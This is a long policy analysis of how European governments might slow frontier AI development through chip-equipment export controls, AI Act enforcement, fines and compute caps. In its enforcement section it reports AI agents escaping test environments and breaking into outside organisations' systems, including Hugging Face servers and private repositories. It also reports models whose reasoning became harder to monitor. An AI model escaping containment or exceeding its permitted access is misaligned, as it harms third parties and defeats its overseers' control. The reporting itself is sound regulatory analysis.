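# Could European governments slow frontier AI development, and by what means?

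## What do frontier AI labs depend on, and what can European governments reach?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which are American or have an American owner. To build a stronger model, a lab needs skilled staff, training data, algorithms and computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that people can easily copy, whereas computing power comes from chips, which officials can count, locate in data centres and stop at a border. Only a few firms in the world can make advanced chips.

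Europe trains few frontier models, but it has a large market of paying customers and companies that supply the chip factories.

### From a chip design to a trained model

Engineers at Nvidia or Google, both in California, design an AI chip and send the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the leading AI chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC builds the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer.

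Each layer goes through the same cycle of steps, which the Dutch machine maker ASML describes in the *Strategic report* section of its annual report for 2025. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist. After baking and developing, reactive gases etch away the material that the resist no longer covers. For some layers, the factory also bombards the silicon with ions to change its electrical properties. Finally, the factory strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. A chip can need up to 100 exposures, according to ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age*, and a wafer can take six months to get through the factory.

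The processor needs fast memory beside it, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then packages processor and memory into one unit, again mostly in Taiwan. Server makers build the units into racks for data centres, which for American labs are most often in the United States. In a training run, a lab links many thousands of these chips and runs them together for weeks or months. The same kinds of chip then run the finished model for customers.

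On this route, the chip never has to enter Europe. Europe's contribution is the equipment that TSMC and the memory makers bought beforehand.

### How lithography machines work

A lithography machine is something like a slide projector in reverse. Light passes through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, or bounces off it, and the optics shrink the image onto the wafer. A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature the machine can print:

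smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process, and it cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. So a chipmaker who wants finer features needs a shorter wavelength or a larger numerical aperture.

DUV immersion machines use 193-nanometre light from argon-fluoride lasers. A thin film of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The machines can print features as small as 38 nanometres, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. These figures imply a k₁ (the process factor in the resolution formula) of about 0.27, which is close to the physical limit for a single exposure. Chipmakers can print finer patterns by splitting one layer over several exposures, known as multiple patterning, but each extra exposure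 adds masks, process steps and chances of misalignment.

EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and can print structures of 13 nanometres in one exposure. The light is hard to make and easily lost. Inside the source, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin, about 25 thousandths of a millimetre wide, into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, then a stronger one turns it into plasma at around 220,000°C, which emits EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second according to ASML, or 60,000 according to ZEISS.

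Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine needs a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has up to 100 layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, but reflects at most 70 per cent of the light that hits it. After ten reflections, less than 3 per cent of the light is left, so the source has to be very powerful. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* describes mirror surfaces polished smooth to less than the thickness of an atom.

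Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay based on interviews with former US and Dutch officials, assigns DUV immersion to chip generations from "40nm" down to "7nm" and EUV to "5nm" and below. These labels are trade names and no longer measure any part of the chip. The boundary has more to do with cost than with physics. Sastry and colleagues note an argument that manufacturers could make high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently. DUV systems also print most layers in microchips, and chipmakers use both types of machine on the same chip, so a halt in DUV exports would hurt the makers of the newest chips too.

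### Why ASML has no rival

ASML, based in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV machines. Its annual report states this, and IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* confirms it. ASML also dominates DUV immersion, where its only competitor is Nikon of Japan.

ASML's monopoly began partly as an accident of American politics. Dylan traces it to 1996, when Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for EUV research and Intel formed a consortium, EUV-LLC, to continue it. ASML and the German optics firm Zeiss set up a European consortium in 1998, and the two groups merged a year later. Tensions between the United States and Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML obtained a licence to make EUV machines, and two years later it completed its purchase of Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also held a licence. That left ASML as the only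 lithography firm with access to the American patents.

Patents alone would not have held off competitors for 25 years. ZEISS hosted a planning workshop on EUV in 1995 and delivered its first series-produced optics in 2012, and the first smartphones with EUV-made chips reached the market in 2018. Estimates put the development cost in the tens of billions of dollars. Much of the knowledge also comes from experience. ASML stations engineers beside its customers' machines, and they learn some repairs, such as rewiring around the nozzle of the light source, only by practice.

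Three other ways of printing fine patterns look unlikely to replace EUV soon in the mass production of leading chips. Canon has invested for years in nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer, but the stamps wear out. Researchers have also proposed writing patterns with many electron beams at once, or using materials that arrange themselves into patterns.

### The European suppliers

ASML had about 5,100 suppliers in 2025, which provided roughly 80 per cent of its materials and parts by value. Only some of the European firms and institutes in the chip chain would be hard to replace.

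| Company or institute | Country | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASML | Netherlands | EUV and DUV lithography machines |
| Zeiss | Germany | Mirrors and illumination systems for EUV, lenses for DUV |
| Trumpf | Germany | The high-power laser that turns tin droplets into plasma |
| Fraunhofer IOF | Germany | Research on mirror coatings, with Zeiss |
| ASM International | Netherlands | Machines that deposit very thin films on the wafer |
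| BESI | Netherlands | Machines that place and bond chips during packaging |
| imec | Belgium | Shared research on new chipmaking processes |

Zeiss is as much a chokepoint as ASML. Its EUV optical system has more than 35,000 parts, and no other company makes one. Trumpf is in a similar position. TRUMPF's *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin* describes the laser that makes up half of the light source. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds the other half, which gives the US government its own leverage over every EUV machine.

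ASM International has a strong position but faces more competition. Van der Lugt (2024) writes in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* that it can deposit films a single atom thick, but American and Japanese firms also sell deposition machines, and American firms lead in etching. BESI also has competitors in packaging equipment. imec sells no production machines. If it stopped working with foreign partners, factories would carry on as before, and the damage would appear years later in the next generations of chips.

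### Machines in use and machines on order

A ban on exports stops chipmakers from getting new machines but does not affect the ones they already have. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard EUV machines and around 130 DUV immersion machines, and planned to raise both by 30 per cent in 2027, to about 85 and 170. Zeiss has delivered more than 300 EUV optical systems since production began, so a year's output of EUV machines is roughly a fifth of all those built so far.

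About 95 per cent of the systems that ASML sold over the past 30 years are still in use, and ASML sells upgrades that let a machine print more wafers per hour. Service and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion of ASML's €11.7 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

But chipmakers want far more capacity than they have. ASML expects its planned output for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of orders, and some customers have asked about machines for 2029 and 2030. No other company makes EUV machines, so a chipmaker that lost its delivery would have to get more out of the machines it had. A ban on deliveries would therefore at first slow growth in chip production without reducing existing production.

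A government could go further and block the spare parts, software and engineers that keep installed machines running. The mirror that collects light in an EUV source typically lasts well over a year before it needs replacing, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. Without new parts, a factory would lose output gradually, at a rate that depends on how many spares it has in stock and how much its own staff can repair.

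Labs also have AI chips already installed in data centres. These chips do not depend on ASML, so a lab could keep training on them whatever happened at the company.

### Who "European governments" are

The relevant powers are divided between the European Union and its member states. The EU makes law for its 27 members on products sold in the single market and runs their common trade policy. Its executive, the European Commission, enforces the AI Act against providers of large models. Member states control national security, export licences, and most decisions on energy and building permits for data centres. The EU keeps a common list of goods that need an export licence, and in November 2025 it added advanced chip-making equipment that the Netherlands already controlled, including DUV immersion machines. But the Dutch government still issues the licences for ASML's machines.

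*Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) argues that the leverage is Dutch rather than European, and that Washington prefers to deal with one capital at a time. A complete stop on exports would end almost all of ASML's business, since less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from Europe. The other 26 EU states would lose much less than the Netherlands, although Germany is home to the ASML suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf, and ASML owns about 11 per cent of the French model developer Mistral AI.

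The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, so it has no vote on the AI Act and runs its own export licensing. The Act binds British companies only where they serve the EU market. The UK has no equivalent of ASML, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the lab's leadership and many of its researchers are subject to British law. Neither the EU nor the Dutch government has comparable authority over a frontier lab.

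### Two meanings of "slow"

Slowing frontier AI can mean delaying the training of stronger models anywhere in the world, or delaying their sale in Europe. One can easily happen without the other. Casteels recounts that in June 2026 Washington told Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its strongest models, and Europeans went without them for nearly three weeks. The order restricted access but gave Anthropic no reason to stop training the next model.

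Which meaning matters depends on the harm a government wants to prevent. Delaying a chatbot's sale may be enough to protect European consumers from it. But Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on deployment alone cannot protect against the most severe risks, because thieves can copy a finished model and a lab can use a dangerous one internally without selling it.

Serving customers and training models are partly linked. Sales pay for training, so a lab that lost its European customers would have less to spend. The chips that serve customers can often train models too. Running models for all users generally takes many times the computing power of training them, according to the same source, so a lab short of chips could ration customers' use and keep its largest training run on schedule. A chip shortage might therefore make services slower or more expensive well before it delayed a new model.

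### Five tests for any measure

Five questions help to compare measures as different as a fine under the AI Act and a halt in machine exports:

1. Who can order it: the EU, one member state, the United Kingdom, or only several of them together?
2. How soon would it take effect, counting both the legal procedure and the time until labs feel it?
3. Does it limit the development of models, or only their sale in Europe?
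4. How could labs and their suppliers avoid it?
5. What retaliation would it invite, and from whom?

The Netherlands' refusal to let EUV machines go to China shows that a measure can look strong on some of these questions and weak on others. One government could order it. It worked at once because, by van der Lugt's account, the Dutch let the export licence lapse in 2019, before ASML had shipped a single EUV machine to China. By restricting China's means of making advanced chips, it restricted the development of models as well as their sale. Chinese chipmakers avoided part of the effect with DUV machines and American deposition and etching tools, which led to a second round of controls in 2023. The United States wanted the restrictions and pressed The Hague to impose them. In the later talks over DUV, van der Lugt reports, Washington even used its support for Ukraine as a bargaining point.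 The same government would oppose a Dutch ban aimed at slowing American labs.

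## What can the EU's AI Act make a frontier lab do?

The European Commission can already use the AI Act against a frontier lab. The European Parliament and the member states adopted the Act in 2024. Most of its articles deal with particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. The duties in that chapter have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. These duties bind any company that supplies such a model in the EU, including American labs that do all their training in the United States.

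### The compute threshold

The heaviest duties apply to "models with systemic risk". *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, places a model in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of outside experts.

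Nvidia's H100, a chip that labs began to use for training in 2023, can perform around 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 10,000 of the chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, and 100,000 would take about three. A frontier lab with a large cluster will therefore pass this threshold early in a run. Only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk when the Commission explained the threshold in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024). A much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, is one criterion for whether a model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

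Article 52 gives a lab two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold, or once the lab knows that it will. Labs reserve computing power in advance, so they can usually tell before training ends. A lab may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. Neither article lets the Commission forbid a training run or requires the lab to pause while officials review the notification. A lab has the same duties for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP as for one just over the threshold.

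The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the member states can block. This power is meant to keep the threshold up to date as algorithms and hardware improve. Lowering it would put more models under supervision but would not limit anyone's training. A binding cap on compute would need a new law.

### What a lab owes, and who decides whether it has done enough

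Every general-purpose model brings some paperwork under Article 53: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the model, must:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave
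- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attackers

These duties could delay a release if a lab found a danger it could not quickly fix. In principle they could also delay development, because Article 55 mentions risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But the Act does not specify how much testing is enough or at what level of risk a lab must stop.

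Companies that sign the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice are presumed to comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), they have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the two articles and show by other means that they do.

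The Code leaves much to the labs' judgment. Martino Lena gives an example from the system card (the published safety report) of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. That decision may have been sound, but OpenAI made it by its own criteria. The Code requires signatories to justify such criteria but doesn't define an adequate justification.

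Regulators also depend on the labs for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November three civil society groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. They asked the EU to build the means to check claims about compute use and test results.

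### From a letter to a recall

Enforcement normally begins with a letter requesting information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission demand the documents a provider has to keep and any other information needed to judge compliance. The letter must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office may talk informally with the provider first.

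If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also use these evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. A Commission regulation of July 2026 sets out the details. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reproduces the text in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

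Officials can ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. They can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. They can have every level of access that the lab gives its own employees, or more, and can tell the lab to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside the labs. The regulation already allows much of the access such a team would need, but only for a particular evaluation.

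*Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, contains the strongest measures. The Commission may request a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the duty of foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU
- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

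The first item does not mention Article 55. If the Commission wants a lab to reduce a danger, it generally has to evaluate the model first, which takes time and skilled staff. It is quicker if the lab cooperates, because the lab can offer commitments during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office and the Commission can then make them binding.

The third item covers only the European market. The Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the Union market in the course of business, whether paid or free. A withdrawal would therefore end the lab's European sales of the model, but the lab could still sell it elsewhere and use it to build the next one.

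The July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures against a provider before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious harm to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding of a breach, and the measures can include keeping a model off the market. This is its fastest tool, but it may also be the easiest to challenge in court, since Article 93 mentions requests but not interim orders, and a lab could argue that a procedural regulation cannot create such a power.

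### The largest fine

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request under Article 93, breaches its duties, refuses access to a model, or refuses to answer an information request. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the last of these is an offence on its own.

The ceiling is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage takes over once turnover passes €500 million, so it sets the limit for any large lab. News reports put OpenAI's revenue for 2025 at about $13 billion. For a decision in 2026, the maximum would be:

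$13 billion × 0.03 = $390 million

That is about 11 days of the company's sales. A decision in 2027 would use 2026 revenue, and every further $10 billion in revenue would add $300 million. Google DeepMind could face a much larger fine if the Commission counted the turnover of its parent, Alphabet, which took in more than $400 billion in 2025.

For a lab in a close race, a fine of 11 days of sales may cost less than a delay of several months. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that Europe needs fines that actually dissuade companies. Fining a lab also takes time. The lab has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and may ask to see the case file. It can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

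### What the Commission has done since August 2026

So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. The AI Office asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. It also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

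In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's controls, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI later warned more than 100 organisations that its agents might have entered their systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Google reported a similar incident with a Gemini model in September.

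In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act requires. This failure to report looks like the simplest breach to establish, at least if the Act covered the models in that test.

On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission whether the Act gave it any way to deal with such incidents. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, answered that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", but he did not announce a plan to do so. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. A few days later, the Commission rejected the idea that Europe needed new safeguards, while its president, Ursula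 von der Leyen, offered to bring the labs together to discuss how to "pace" AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, which became known in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests to advanced providers asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

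Formal proceedings may now be close. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could open the cases that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a more cautious spokesperson, who said two days later that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. Five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, neither lab had faced a fine or a restriction under the Act. The companies may also be able to point out that the July incidents took place when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching them.

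Staffing probably explains some of the slow pace. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the AI Office employs more than 140 people, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds. Just before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number in the unit that evaluates models at 36. Both figures amount to only slightly more than one specialist for each company that received a letter. Outside experts can help with evaluations, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, but it could hardly examine several frontier models in depth at once. Benifei thinks the AI Office has sufficient legal powers but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

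### Does the Act cover a model that a lab never sells?

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would depend largely on whether the Act applies to a model in testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release.

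The Act's wording strongly supports the product reading. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* identifies two exclusions. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(8) puts research, testing and development before market placement outside the Act's scope.

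The exemption in Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. The exception fits the incident poorly because, although the agents broke into a working company, nobody at OpenAI had set up a trial on Hugging Face's servers.

The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Two articles of the Act fit this view. One requires a lab to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will meet the threshold, which can happen well before release. The other, Article 55, covers risks from development. According to Faisal, officials also seem to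 hold that the research exemption no longer protects a lab once an escaped agent causes harm outside it, for example to Hugging Face's users in the EU. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Article 2(8) may not be much of an obstacle in some of the incidents. Anthropic's three cases involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal test model, and Faisal describes only the test model as unreleased. If a lab has already placed a model on the EU market, later tests of that model do not take place "prior" to its release, so Article 2(8) gives the lab little protection. The Commission would have a better case over those tests than over tests of a model that no customer has used.

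The hardest case is a model that a lab only ever uses internally. Suppose an American lab trains a model in Texas with 10^27 FLOP, gives no customers access to it, and has its researchers use it to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models.

On the product reading, the lab has no duties under the Act for this model, because it has supplied nothing to the Union market and both exclusions apply. It does not have to notify the Commission, test the model under Article 55 or report an escape. If it decides a year later to sell the model in Europe, its duties begin then, after it has already used the model for a year to help develop a successor.

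Under the Commission's interpretation of the Act, a lab that plans to sell a model in the EU eventually should notify the Commission during training, and should assess and reduce the model's risks from the first day of pre-training. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat later versions from the same large pre-training run as one model. If a lab sold a smaller or safer version in Europe, the Act might therefore also cover the internal version.

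If the lab never sells any version, the Commission has much less to rely on. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service, and this lab has done neither with the Texas model. The Commission could turn to recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and the use does not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a model which builds the lab's next commercial product is essential to that product. The lab would answer that its customers buy and use only the next model. Recitals help judges interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the lab seems to have the stronger position unless the model escapes and harms someone in Europe.

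Even a victory in court might not give the Commission much control. It could demand documents, send evaluators and request mitigation. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that mitigation might include cutting off a model's internet access until the lab has fixed a safety problem. A request to suspend training would go further, and the Act does not mention one. The Commission would have to show that a model in Texas posed a systemic risk to the Union and that no milder measure would be enough. A lab that refused would risk a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover. Withdrawing a model from the market would have no effect if it had no customers, and Article 93 allows the Commission to withdraw "the model", which does not obviously include the lab's other products in Europe.

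## Would a cap on training compute or a closed European market slow the labs?

The AI Act does not limit training compute, so a cap would need a new law that forbids training above a set number of FLOP. Such a ban would only work where European law applies, so governments might also make compliance a condition for selling in Europe, or shut the labs out entirely. Either step could affect a lab in California, but only through the income it earns in Europe.

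### How a compute cap would work

A regulator can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware. A standard language model needs about six operations for each parameter (a number that training adjusts) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). For a model that uses a trillion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

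On the hardware side, 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take 35 days to do the same work. If a lab's two figures were far apart, an inspector could ask the lab to explain the difference.

The law would also have to define what counts as a single training run. Labs build new models on top of old ones, train them on data that other models generate, and improve them through further rounds of training. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the compute used for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning towards a model's total. If a cap left out any of these, labs would shift more of their compute to it.

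Checking that labs comply with a cap is harder than counting the compute they use. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a dependable cap would require governments to gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that made the cap easier to get round. Governments would also need devices that can distinguish training from ordinary use and withstand tampering by a state, and these are still at an early stage. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes also limiting the computing power used to run models, and having chipmakers build the limits into their chips.

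Europe could do some of the monitoring for a compute cap alone. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws roughly 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a grid operator, and EU law already requires data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use. But inspectors could not tell from energy use what the chips are computing. A lab could also spread a run over several sites, each too small to attract attention. European inspectors would have to rely on the lab's own records for a run in Texas.

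### What a European cap would reach

Very little frontier training happens in Europe. Poleg's charts of a database of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI show that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute at the frontier. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) cites figures showing that 73 per cent of foundation models since 2017 have come from the United States and 15 per cent from China.

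The chips are in much the same places. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project called Europe 2031, quotes an assumption that the United States has 87 per cent of the total in 2026 and China 11 per cent, which leaves about 2 per cent for everyone else. The project expects Europe to have around 5 per cent by 2031. *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (Cuomo, 2026) reports that the Commission plans to reach 15 per cent by 2030. A cap would then apply to more computing power, but it would also discourage the companies that the Commission hopes will build in Europe.

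A cap on training inside the EU would mostly restrict European developers such as Mistral AI, because American labs could comply by continuing to train in the United States.

Planning and electricity rules have the same limitation. The Dutch government froze permits for the largest data centres in 2022 and later confined them to a few locations. Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting most new data centres around Dublin, where they were straining the supply. These measures need no new EU law and would probably provoke little retaliation. But they block only new data centres, most of which would have stored files or served customers, so their effect on frontier training is close to zero.

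European governments have more control over AI researchers than over chips. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, is among the leading countries in AI researchers per head, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). American labs also run research offices in Zurich, Paris and London. Governments could forbid residents to work on any training run above the cap, wherever the chips were. Researchers could then emigrate or move to other projects. Replacing them would delay the lab's project but probably not stop it.

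### Google DeepMind and British law

A British cap on training compute could reach the leadership of Google DeepMind, which Google created in 2023 by merging DeepMind, in London, with its Brain team in California. The lab trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips, mostly in data centres outside Britain, so a cap that applied only to data centres in Britain would miss most of its training. To cover training abroad, Parliament would have to make it an offence for a British company or resident to direct or assist a run above the limit anywhere in the world. There is a precedent in the Bribery Act 2010, which covers bribes that British companies pay abroad.

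The UK Parliament can also act fast, and passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in under a week. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to law, and its duties on large models applied a year after that. At that pace, an EU cap proposed in January 2027 would apply in the spring of 2031. The EU can act faster when its members agree, as in 2021, when the Covid certificate took three months.

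British ministers have some powers that could interfere with DeepMind's work. The Export Control Act 2002 allows them to require licences for sending technology abroad, including electronically, mainly on security grounds. If they added model weights or training methods to the list of controlled technology, staff in London might need a licence to share them with colleagues in California. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block some transfers of companies and assets in sensitive fields, including AI, so they might be able to stop Google from moving DeepMind's intellectual property overseas. Parliament wrote neither law to limit training, and Google would surely challenge an attempt to use either one that way in court.

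Google could respond by moving work on its next model to its Californian teams. Some London researchers would follow, while others would join rivals or stay in Britain, and the reorganisation might delay DeepMind by months. OpenAI and Anthropic could carry on, and might hire some of the people Google lost. Britain can disrupt one lab, but it would have less effect on the overall pace of frontier development.

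### How algorithmic progress erodes a fixed cap

Even if every country adopted the cap and enforced it perfectly, it would weaken each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year.

If training compute were capped at 10^26 FLOP when the best model had used 10^27, a lab that obeyed the cap would need a tenfold gain in efficiency to match that model. If efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, this would take ln(10)/ln(*a*) years.

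| | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Efficiency grows 60-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time until a capped run matches the 10^27 model | 25 months | 7 months |
| Cap needed after two years to hold capability at its original level | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Hardware for a run at that lower cap | 10,000 H100s for 32 days | 100 H100s for 8 days |

On the figures in the right-hand column, a regulator would have to police clusters that a university department can afford. The AI Act took four years and three months to start applying to large models, and even at the slow rate, efficiency would improve 100-fold in that time. A cap written in 2027 would be badly out of date before it applied, unless the law lowered it automatically.

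A fixed cap still slows progress, because labs can no longer add computing power. Stanford HAI puts growth in the computing power behind models at roughly 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Researchers often multiply this by the growth in efficiency to get the growth in "effective compute". If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, effective compute grows about 10-fold a year without a cap and 3-fold with one. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so progress under the cap continues at 48 per cent of its former speed. If efficiency grows 60-fold a year, progress continues at 77 per cent.

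This calculation assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate under a cap. Improvement might slow, since researchers often need large experiments to discover which ideas work at scale, but AI models that do research could speed it up. Barnett expects governments to need some restrictions on AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months, and these would be much more intrusive than data centre inspections. A training cap also doesn't limit the gains that reasoning models make by computing for longer after training.

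### A market open only to models under the cap

The EU could apply the cap to training outside its territory by banning the sale of any model trained with more compute than the cap allows. Similarly, since 2013 it has banned the sale of new cosmetics that companies tested on animals to meet EU requirements, even if the tests took place elsewhere. But in 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that companies could sell cosmetics in the EU that they had tested on animals to meet another country's rules, such as China's, as long as they did not use the results to prove the products' safety in the EU.

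Labs could get around a cap in a similar way, by training a large model for the rest of the world and a small one for Europe. If the cap were a tenth of the compute used in the frontier run, the second model would add about 10 per cent to the computing bill. Labs already sell several models at different prices. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research firm's profile of the company, lists Sonnet 5.5 at a fifth of the price of Fable 5.1.

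The small model might be quite good, because a lab can train it on the outputs of the large one, which is called distillation. The EU could count the large model's compute towards the small model's total, but it would then have to prove where the training data came from. Europeans would get a weaker product, while the lab could still offer its largest model elsewhere and use it for its own research.

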